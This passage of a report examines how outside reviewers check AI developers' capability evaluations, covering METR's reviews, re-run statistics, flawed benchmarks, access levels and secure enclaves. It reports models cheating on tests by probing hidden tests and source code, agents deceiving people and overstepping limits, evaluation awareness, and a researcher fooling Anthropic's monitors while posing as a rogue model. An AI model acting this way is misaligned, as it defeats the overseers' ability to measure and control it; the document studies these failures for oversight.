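The lowest probability that employees could choose on the questionnaire was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody expected the model to meet the threshold, even though a 40% chance would be a poor basis for calling the risk very low.

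METR also thought the survey's wording might steer respondents. The title referred to ASL-4, the Anthropic safety level that the company was trying to rule out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think these conversations had put strong pressure on the employees, but it saw only summaries of them.

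METR also found a counting error using the new material. One of the five employees had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, but Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative. The correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer. In March, METR had written that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It had questioned the follow-up then, but it could find the mistake only once it had more detail about what those employees had said.

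The argument had gaps that a better survey would not have closed. Anthropic had ruled out only full automation, but research could still speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the overall direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without showing that the danger would appear in AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

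METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated research in a key field. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been true but would have left out the more important finding that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

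This review also has two versions. The original covers the report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated one allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. In the update, METR removed the significant issue about the missing answer and a minor issue about the report leaving out the word "modest" when the survey had asked about modest improvements to the model's tools. METR again tells readers to prefer the original. It promised another update if Anthropic's published changes affected its opinion.

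| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or less capable models |
| Main non-public material | Full report, internal counter-review, sample test data | Full report, internal counter-review | Survey questions, internal review, monitoring results |
| Questioning | Checklist, five further questions, one interview | More than two dozen questions | Correspondence about the survey and other evidence |
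| Issues in the earlier version | 6 significant, 17 minor | 8 significant, 15 minor | 5 significant, 4 minor |
| Issues in the later version | 3 significant, 9 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |
| METR's view of the conclusion | Agrees | Agrees, partly because of weeks of public use | Agrees, but not on the report's evidence alone |

The number of issues measures how well a report supports its conclusion, but it is only weak evidence of how safe the model is. For example, Anthropic could remove an issue by inserting the word "modest" without changing Opus 4.6's capabilities.

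### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

Anthropic's models were already in public use when METR completed its reviews, whereas OpenAI brought in outsiders before it released gpt-oss, while they could still change the tests. OpenAI was testing whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High", the threshold for dangerous capability in OpenAI's safety framework.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names three reviewers: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and Daniel Kang. They received a draft of the research paper and non-public details of the training data and methods, and had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

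METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. According to METR (2025), OpenAI counted 9 of these as adopted, while METR's own figures add up to 8. The difference may come from one of the six urgent requests, which METR considered only partly met. It counted the other five as implemented.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a model's classification could depend heavily on this test. METR, which reviewed only the methods, asked OpenAI to check the test and to train the attack version on more material like it. OpenAI improved the measurement by switching to a corrected version of the test, because the old one had overestimated performance, and running all the models again. It also improved the elicitation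 by adding laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the training data.

OpenAI limited reviewers to recommendations that concerned elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology company that extensively retrained the model and then published it.

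METR also asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threats and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not disclose them or the reasons for them. In the invented case, this would be like letting the reviewer examine how the developer arrived at the 22% but not see the 25% that it had to stay below.

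### The case for and against method review

METR distinguishes reviews from holistic assessments. In a review, the developer presents its evidence and argument, and an outsider criticises them. In a holistic assessment, the outsider makes its own case for how large the risk is and may choose different threats and methods from the developer's. METR tried this at four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

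Reviewing a developer's methods is faster and cheaper than running outside tests. METR needed two weeks to draft its comments on the Opus 4.6 report, and the gpt-oss reviewers needed no large computing budget. Review was the right choice for gpt-oss because a weak attack by an outsider would have revealed little about a strong one. OpenAI hopes to use method review in other areas where outsiders cannot practically run the tests or where no outside tests exist. This is riskier as a general policy, because the developer controls much of the access that makes outside testing practical and could offer documents instead of that access.

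A review can also find faults that repeating an evaluation would not reveal. If METR had repeated Anthropic's survey with another 16 employees, it would have collected more answers to the same badly designed question. A model that cannot fully automate research might still dangerously accelerate it, and METR could find this gap in the argument by reading it.

The main objection to method review is that the developer frames the question and selects the evidence. OpenAI decided which attackers counted, and Anthropic decided which staff to survey and what to ask them. METR could criticise these choices, but it was still responding to the developers' accounts. Many of its best objections came from work it had done elsewhere. It knew about the cheating from its own tests of Opus 4.6, and it doubted the survey partly because its own trials had shown how badly software developers judge the effect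 of AI on their work. A reviewer with no testing experience would have had much less basis for challenging Anthropic's account. Method review may require fewer resources partly because the reviewer has already done independent testing.

The review also depends on the developer's good faith. METR acknowledged after the October 2025 review that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the process. More interviews would help, and an examiner could also ask for documents to support a few randomly chosen answers on the checklist. If one of ten answers is false, checking three at random finds it only 30% of the time, assuming the documents would expose it. But not knowing which three the examiner would pick might discourage the developer from giving a false answer.

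METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews and never recorded a critical issue. The risks may have been low, but these reviews cannot show how the process would work if METR believed a model was dangerous and Anthropic stood to lose a major product, especially as Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review. Outside review is also not yet routine. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so.

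## Re-running a developer's evaluations and running new ones

Many of METR's best objections to Anthropic's reports came from tests that METR ran itself. An examiner with access to the model can re-run the developer's own evaluation (re-performance) or design a new one (independent derivation).

Re-performance can detect whether the developer of the hypothetical model made up its 22% score, left out some successful attempts, or gave the model less computing power than reported. In each case, following the stated procedure should produce a different score. But re-performance repeats any weakness in the procedure itself.

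Designing a new evaluation can expose weak prompts or badly chosen tasks in the developer's evaluation, or a danger that the developer never tested for. It doesn't always require the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models in which the companies had no part. However, if the new result differs from the developer's, the examiner can't tell from the numbers alone whether the developer misreported its result or just tested differently. An examiner should therefore start by re-running the original test if the concern is the developer's honesty, and build a new one if the concern is the quality of the test.

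### When the second run gives 30%

Suppose the examiner re-runs the 200 tasks and the model completes 60 (30%) instead of 44 (22%). Some difference is normal, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the examiner treats the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 200), or about 4.4 percentage points. The 8-point difference is about 1.8 standard errors, below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance, so the re-run does not show that the developer misreported anything.

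The re-run still undermines the safety claim. The new score of 30% is above the 25% threshold, and so is the combined result of the two runs, 104 successes in 400 attempts (26%). This doesn't prove that the model is over the threshold, since the 95% interval around the new score runs from about 24% to 36%. But the developer can no longer claim with any confidence that the model is under it. The examiner should report both findings, because a reader who learns only that the re-run "did not contradict" the developer will assume that the model passed.

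With 1,000 tasks and the same two percentages, the standard error falls to about 2.0 points and z rises to about 4.1. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 pairs of runs. Something other than chance must explain the gap, but it could as easily be a newer version of the model or a larger computing budget as a false report.

The examiner can learn more from the original 200 tasks by comparing the runs task by task. The calculation above treats the runs as unrelated, although both used the same tasks and a model tends to solve the same easy ones each time. Here are two ways in which the totals of 44 and 60 could arise:

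| | Results vary a lot from run to run | Results are mostly stable |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in both runs | 13 | 40 |
| Solved only in the developer's run | 31 | 4 |
| Solved only in the re-run | 47 | 20 |
| Solved in neither run | 109 | 136 |
| z | 1.8 | 3.3 |

Only the tasks with different outcomes matter. If chance is the only cause, about half of them should favour each run. The usual test, McNemar's test, divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. In the stable case, this gives (20 − 4) / √24, or about 3.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with only 200 tasks.

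The comparison also gives the examiner a list of 20 tasks to investigate. If the developer's transcripts show that the model ran out of time on 15 of them, the time limit is probably the cause. The developer has to hand over the result for each task to make this possible, but many published reports give only the total.

A re-run can't show how many times the developer ran the test. Suppose the model's true success rate is 26%, and the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the lowest score. If the runs are independent, that score will average roughly 22%, about 3.6 points below the true rate. Every transcript behind it is genuine, and an examiner who gets 26% will attribute the gap to chance. To catch this, the examiner needs a complete record of the runs.

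### Choosing which evaluations to re-run

Suppose a developer relies on 40 evaluations, two of which it misreported, and the examiner has time to re-run only eight, picked at random. The chance that the sample leaves out the first misreported evaluation is 32/40, and the chance that it then leaves out the second is 31/39. The chance of including at least one is therefore 1 − (32 × 31) / (40 × 39), or about 36%. The examiner would need to re-run 12 evaluations for a better than even chance, and 27 for a 90% chance.

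The examiner may re-run a misreported evaluation and still not notice the misreporting. If the developer lowered a score from 30% to 22% on a test of 200 tasks, comparing the totals would show a statistically significant difference only about 45% of the time. The examiner who re-runs eight evaluations therefore has about a one in six chance of catching at least one of the two false results, so eight successful re-runs are weak evidence about the other 32 evaluations. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could rule out significant deception by a developer only at the highest of their four assurance levels, which they do not yet consider feasible.

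The examiner can do much better by choosing the evaluations that matter most. Suppose only ten of the 40 have scores close enough to their thresholds for a modest error to change the decision, and both false results are among them. If the examiner re-runs eight of those ten, it has only about a 2% chance of missing both. A developer who expected this could report 5% instead of 30% to keep the result out of this group. The examiner should therefore also re-run a few of the others at random. These may not include the false result, but if they do, a single re-run will easily expose such a large falsehood.

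### Why honest re-runs differ

Two honest examiners can test the same model on the same tasks and get very different results because they count successes differently. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a reliability of 50%. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

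| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although METR used the same runs for all three. Each rule can be defended. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, and finding the exploit takes skill too. METR had set out to produce its own figure, but it considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on long-term trends and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

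Time horizons can be very uncertain even without a dispute over cheating. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR saw too few failures to tell where the model's ability ended. A second examiner's estimate of 30 hours would have been consistent with METR's.

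The harness can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions that tests general reasoning rather than dangerous abilities. In September 2026 its maker, ARC Prize, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness.

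ARC Prize publishes both scores and labels them. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Many readers missed the distinction. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

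The stronger harness is usually the right one for a dangerous-capability test, because an attacker would use whatever features made the model more effective. An outside examiner may not know which features those are. OpenAI knew when it saw Sol's low score, and it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) to explain what the official harness was missing. It had a commercial reason to do this, because the low score made its product look weak. A low score on a dangerous-capability test helps the developer release the model, so the developer has much less reason to tell the examiner that the harness is too weak.

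### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

An earlier dispute about a mathematics test shows why the examiner also needs tasks that the developer has not seen. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, unpublished problems made by the research organisation Epoch AI. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25%, while models such as GPT-4 scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the development of FrontierMath and that a contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this until the day of the announcement.

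The Decoder reported that OpenAI also had many of the problems and their solutions before it announced the score. According to Epoch's statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on this material. Epoch kept a separate set of problems that OpenAI could not see. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but told readers that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the unseen problems. That set was still in development at the time.

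When Epoch later ran its own test of o3, it got a lower score than OpenAI had announced. A developer can get a higher score by using more computing power, a better harness, a different version of the model or a different selection of problems, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI invented its figure or broke the agreement. A lower re-run shows only that the first score does not hold under the second set of conditions. To find out why, the examiner has to change the conditions one at a time.

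Problems the developer has never had can help show whether a model has learned the answers to an evaluation. If the model solves 40% of the problems the developer has had but only 15% of equally hard new ones, it has probably learned some of the answers. Re-running the first set would not reveal this, because the model would solve 40% again.

Epoch was also in an awkward position, because it was checking a score that mattered to a client. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had also commissioned it to write even harder problems, and promised that in future it would tell contributors about industry funding and data access from the start.

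### Faulty tasks survive a faithful re-run

Re-running a test exactly also reproduces any mistakes in it. In May 2026 Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

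Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections, while the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. The errors therefore made little difference to which model looked best, but similar errors could matter more for a safety threshold, which depends on the score itself. If a similar share of questions in a test of dangerous knowledge had errors that caused correct answers to be marked wrong, every model would look less dangerous than it was, and every faithful re-run would reproduce the low scores.

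SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming problems, had similar faults. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Because the flawed tests lower scores and this exposure can raise them, nobody could correct an old score by simply adding a few points.

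In the invented case, an examiner that re-runs all 200 tasks without noticing the 24 broken ones might report confirming the developer's 22%, although the correct score is 25%. It would do better to spend the first day reading the tasks the model failed, especially any that no model has ever solved. This method review costs much less than running the test again.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The fullest published case of an independent derivation is METR's Frontier Risk Report from May 2026. METR asked its own question instead of checking a developer's conclusion. It examined whether the AI agents that companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to stop.

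Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR says each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their confidential information could be disclosed, METR wrote the public report.

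METR divided its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess the agents' means, it used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do.

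To judge motive, METR relied mainly on real incidents, which it collected from system cards, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. It gave little weight to tests of what the models tend to do, or to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. It rated how far each agent had knowingly exceeded its permitted limits and how much it had done to hide this. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious step to gain long-term power.

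METR judged opportunity by looking at how the companies monitored their agents. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR says they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. The leading models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what its researcher had done.

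METR concluded overall that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Re-running a company's tests could not have produced this conclusion, because no single test addressed the question. METR also combined kinds of evidence that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. For example, an incident during real work can expose misbehaviour by a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

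METR still depended on the companies for much of its evidence, just as an auditor who develops an independent estimate may use the client's sales figures. Its argument about monitoring relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic had already given METR one wrong answer about training pressure on reasoning in 2025, apparently by accident. The companies also chose which private incidents to report, and they could not report incidents that their monitors had missed.

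The published findings have further gaps. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without any public notice, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and left. Companies could also remove details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good working relationships influenced how readily it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The findings are therefore better evidence about the industry as a whole than about any one of the four companies.

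### Testing Anthropic's claim about its own speed

METR's next assessment was narrower. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that its models did not yet speed up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one year. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic invited METR to examine this claim and gave it 11 weeks of access to internal test scores, training data and staff.

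In its answer, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that one part of this work was close to a re-performance. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR found an acceleration of 1.9 times, while Anthropic had reported 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Both figures could be correct, but a reader with only the lower one would have underestimated the current pace.

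METR also estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI. If total progress has doubled in speed, AI's share would make research roughly 1.8 times as fast, a little below Anthropic's threshold of two. But the range for the total is 1.3 to 3, so the evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic is above or below that threshold. METR found that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

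Outsiders can't repeat METR's analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public now has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is more independent and equally competent.

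### Mistakes that both parties make

A second test adds little if it is likely to fail for the same reason as the first. If the developer and the examiner each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes have unrelated causes, both will miss it 4% of the time. If both would miss it for the same reason, such as a harness that discards the model's earlier reasoning, both will miss it 20% of the time. The examiner's agreement would then add nothing, even if the examiner had worked honestly and designed its own tasks.

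Weak elicitation is the mistake that outside examiners are most likely to share with the developer, because they often start from the developer's instructions. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a guide to setting up the harness for METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a guide can make the examiner's test much stronger, but the examiner may miss a useful technique if the guide omits it. One partial remedy is to keep increasing the computing budget and improving the tools until the score stops rising. Another is to invite a separate team that has not seen the guide.

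Evaluation awareness, which the International AI Safety Report (2026) describes in some current models, is harder to deal with. A model that recognises the developer's test will probably recognise a faithful copy, and perhaps also the examiner's new test. Its good behaviour would then mislead both the developer and the examiner.

METR noticed that Sol often reasoned about the evaluation it was in. The model also cheated and hid misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, which METR found reassuring in one respect, since it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. If a future model misbehaves much less, METR may become more worried, because the model might only have learned to avoid detection. A perfect score on a re-run would not show whether the model had improved or was only avoiding detection. METR believes an examiner would need deep access to the developer's internal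 systems to find out, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

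## What access the examiner needs for each kind of claim

An outside examiner who tests a model before release often gets little more than a connection to it. That is enough to try the examiner's own tasks, but not to find out how the developer in the invented case arrived at 22%. Brundage and colleagues list more than 30 kinds of access and information an examiner might use, from simple queries to informal conversations with staff. The table shows the minimum an examiner would need to test each of the six claims.

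| Claim | Least access needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the released one | Queries to both the tested version and the product, plus version records | The developer may change the product later, or send the examiner's requests to a different model |
| The test ran as described | Logs of every run, with prompts, tool use, retries and computing budget | The logs may leave out a run, and computing records reveal only large gaps |
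| The developer computed the score correctly | The scoring rules, and the result and transcript for each task, including the model's raw reasoning | Someone, or the model itself, may have altered the transcripts |
| Elicitation was strong enough | A version without safeguards, the developer's best harness and a large computing budget; fine-tuning if attackers could get the weights | Somebody may later find a better method |
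| The tasks measure the danger | The tasks and answers, plus training records that show whether the model had seen them | Success in a test may not carry over to the real world |
| The threshold justifies the conclusion | The unredacted risk report, internal documents on the threshold, and staff interviews | Experts may disagree about how much risk is acceptable |

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and fine-tuning changes them through further training. The developer can easily provide run logs and transcripts, because its software normally produces them. Interviews are most useful for examining the threshold, because a final document rarely shows which objections the company overruled.

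### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

A developer may keep dozens of saved versions of a model, and a version's name doesn't prove that this version is the one running on the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that examiners develop statistical signatures. In a simple form, the examiner sends the same prompts many times to the tested version and to the product, and compares how often each answer appears.

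Suppose the tested version answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, and the product does so 60% of the time. After 20 attempts with each, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be chance. After 400 each, the same gap is about three standard errors, so the two probably differ. If the developer also reveals the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, the examiner can read the 70% directly and needs far fewer queries.

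A mismatch in answers is stronger evidence than a match, because two versions of a model can give the same answers to the examiner's prompts and differ on others. For example, a version with extra training in virology might answer everyday questions as before. The examiner should also send some queries from an ordinary customer account that the developer can't link to the examiner. Otherwise, the developer could give the examiner the tested model and everyone else a different one.

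Some products send different requests to different models. If 5% of requests go to a cheaper model, an examiner who sends 20 requests has a 36% chance of never reaching it. With 100 requests the chance is below 1%, but the examiner still has to notice that a few of the answers came from another model.

A cryptographic hash would give firmer proof that the developer is running the model the examiner tested. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different code. The examiner would record the hash of the weights it tested, and the hardware in the developer's data centre would report a signed hash of the weights it has loaded. But developers often compress a model to run it more cheaply, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. They would have to submit the compressed version for testing or show how they had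 made it.

A product can change even when its model's weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes in the system around the model, such as its instructions, filters, tools and memory. If the developer in the invented case gives its model a web browser a week after the test, the hash stays the same, but the 22% figure no longer applies to the product customers are using. The examiner therefore also needs the configuration records and a way to learn about later changes.

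*OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, warns that under one common access arrangement, the audited model can drift away from the one in production. Auditors who have to work under the owner's usage rules and resource limits avoid this problem but have less freedom. A purpose-built interface lets the company decide in advance which audits are possible.

An examiner can also confirm that the tested and released models are identical and still miss the riskiest one. Companies have internal research models and tools with wider permissions than their public products. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. An audit of OpenAI's released models would not have covered that prototype.

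### What queries alone can miss

To test a model's ability, the examiner needs a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Public products refuse many of them, so their scores reflect the safeguards as well as the model's ability. Suppose the invented model can solve 44 of the 200 tasks, but the safeguards block it on 30 of those 44. An examiner with an ordinary account would count 14 successes, or 7%. That is a fair measure of what a typical customer can do, but it greatly understates what someone could do after bypassing the safeguards.

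Adan and colleagues describe AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluators that sets open-ended queries as the minimum access and access to the model's internals as the ideal. They also cite a 2024 paper in which Casper and colleagues found that queries alone were insufficient for many rigorous audits. That paper predates today's agents, so it can't show how much current models would conceal from an examiner who only sees their answers.

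A more recent case suggests that the problem remains. GPT-5.5's written reasoning often identified a task as a possible test. Apollo Research could tell only because it had access to that reasoning as well as the model's answers. This is one case, not a controlled comparison, so it shows that deeper access can reveal something important but not how often it does.

Fine-tuning access matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It can also help with a closed model that someone might steal, or one that seems to be hiding an ability.

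### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as loose and highly uncertain.

| Level | Main access | Main methods | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, raw reasoning, control over safety filters, some internal information | The auditor's own tests, limited red-teaming, document review, key interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; documents that don't match practice; concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
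| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to internals, samples of logs and training data, computing records, interviews across the company | Reproducing a sample of internal evaluations, extensive red-teaming, matching tested and deployed models | Negligence, cherry-picked results, broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
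| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data, authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring over several years, review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, short-notice inspections | Hardware checks, several independent teams, attacks on the verification system | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Unknown methods of evasion, unknown flaws in the cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

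**Reproducing the developer's own evaluations starts at AAL-2.** At AAL-1, an auditor may run excellent tests of its own and find nothing dangerous, but it largely accepts what the company tells it, including written representations such as the answers to METR's assurance checklist. The auditor might measure a score of 20% on its own tasks without learning whether the developer's reported 22% was genuine. A developer therefore claims too much if it advertises an AAL-1 audit as confirmation of its internal results.

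At AAL-2, the auditor reproduces only a sample of the evaluations. If the developer chooses the sample, it can leave out any evaluations it has misreported. To detect cherry-picking, the auditor also needs the complete record of runs.

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable in January 2026 and estimated AAL-2 would be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting intellectual property and standardising methods. The AAL-2 estimate looks partly right, because METR's study of Anthropic's research speed and its Frontier Risk Report both had important features of AAL-2, including deep access to internal information. However, each addressed a specific question, and neither was a full audit of a developer's evaluations before a release.

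Brundage and colleagues estimated that, if significant investment began soon, the higher levels might be reached in early 2027 (AAL-3) and late 2027 (AAL-4). They called these dates uncertain.

### Checking without taking secrets away

The simplest way to protect confidential material is to keep it on site. Examiners read it in a secure room or on monitored company devices and take away only agreed notes. Brundage and colleagues compare this with company takeovers, where a "clean team" reads the target's confidential files but takes no part in decisions that would create a conflict of interest. A developer can also divide the work so that no examiner sees both the training methods and the security plans.

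Reading rooms suit documents and interviews, but they limit when and where examiners can work. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need simpler procedures and technical infrastructure that can handle more work.

Secure enclaves might provide part of that infrastructure. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a program on data without letting anyone outside it, including the machine's owner, read the data. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a statement of exactly which software is running. An examiner could then test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions.

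In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Each side put its confidential material on its own server and gave the other side an invented version with the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test code using the invented versions.
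3. Both sides reviewed the code, could check the attestation, and approved the run.
4. The real material went into the enclave in encrypted form, the code ran, and the agreed recipient got the results. The enclave then shut down.

The "real" material consisted of GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds. Most of the time went on reaching agreement, even though neither side was risking real secrets.

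The pilot left other problems unsolved. The outside researcher could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. A large model runs on many chips at once, and the timing of the messages between them might leak information. Both sides also had to trust the attestation services, which NVIDIA and Microsoft ran.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot did not protect either side's actual secrets, and describes a later pilot that did. In the later pilot, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. This is progress, particularly for keeping test questions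 out of training data, although Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models.

An enclave proves that the approved code ran on the approved model. It doesn't prove that customers use the same model, and it doesn't fix a weak harness. Enclaves also suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigations, because an examiner who wants to follow up a strange answer may need new code, which both sides then have to approve.

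Similar tools can protect training data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how outsiders ran tests on a private dataset held by the research group EleutherAI without revealing its contents. An examiner could use this approach to look for the 200 test tasks in a developer's training data, although a simple search would miss reworded copies.

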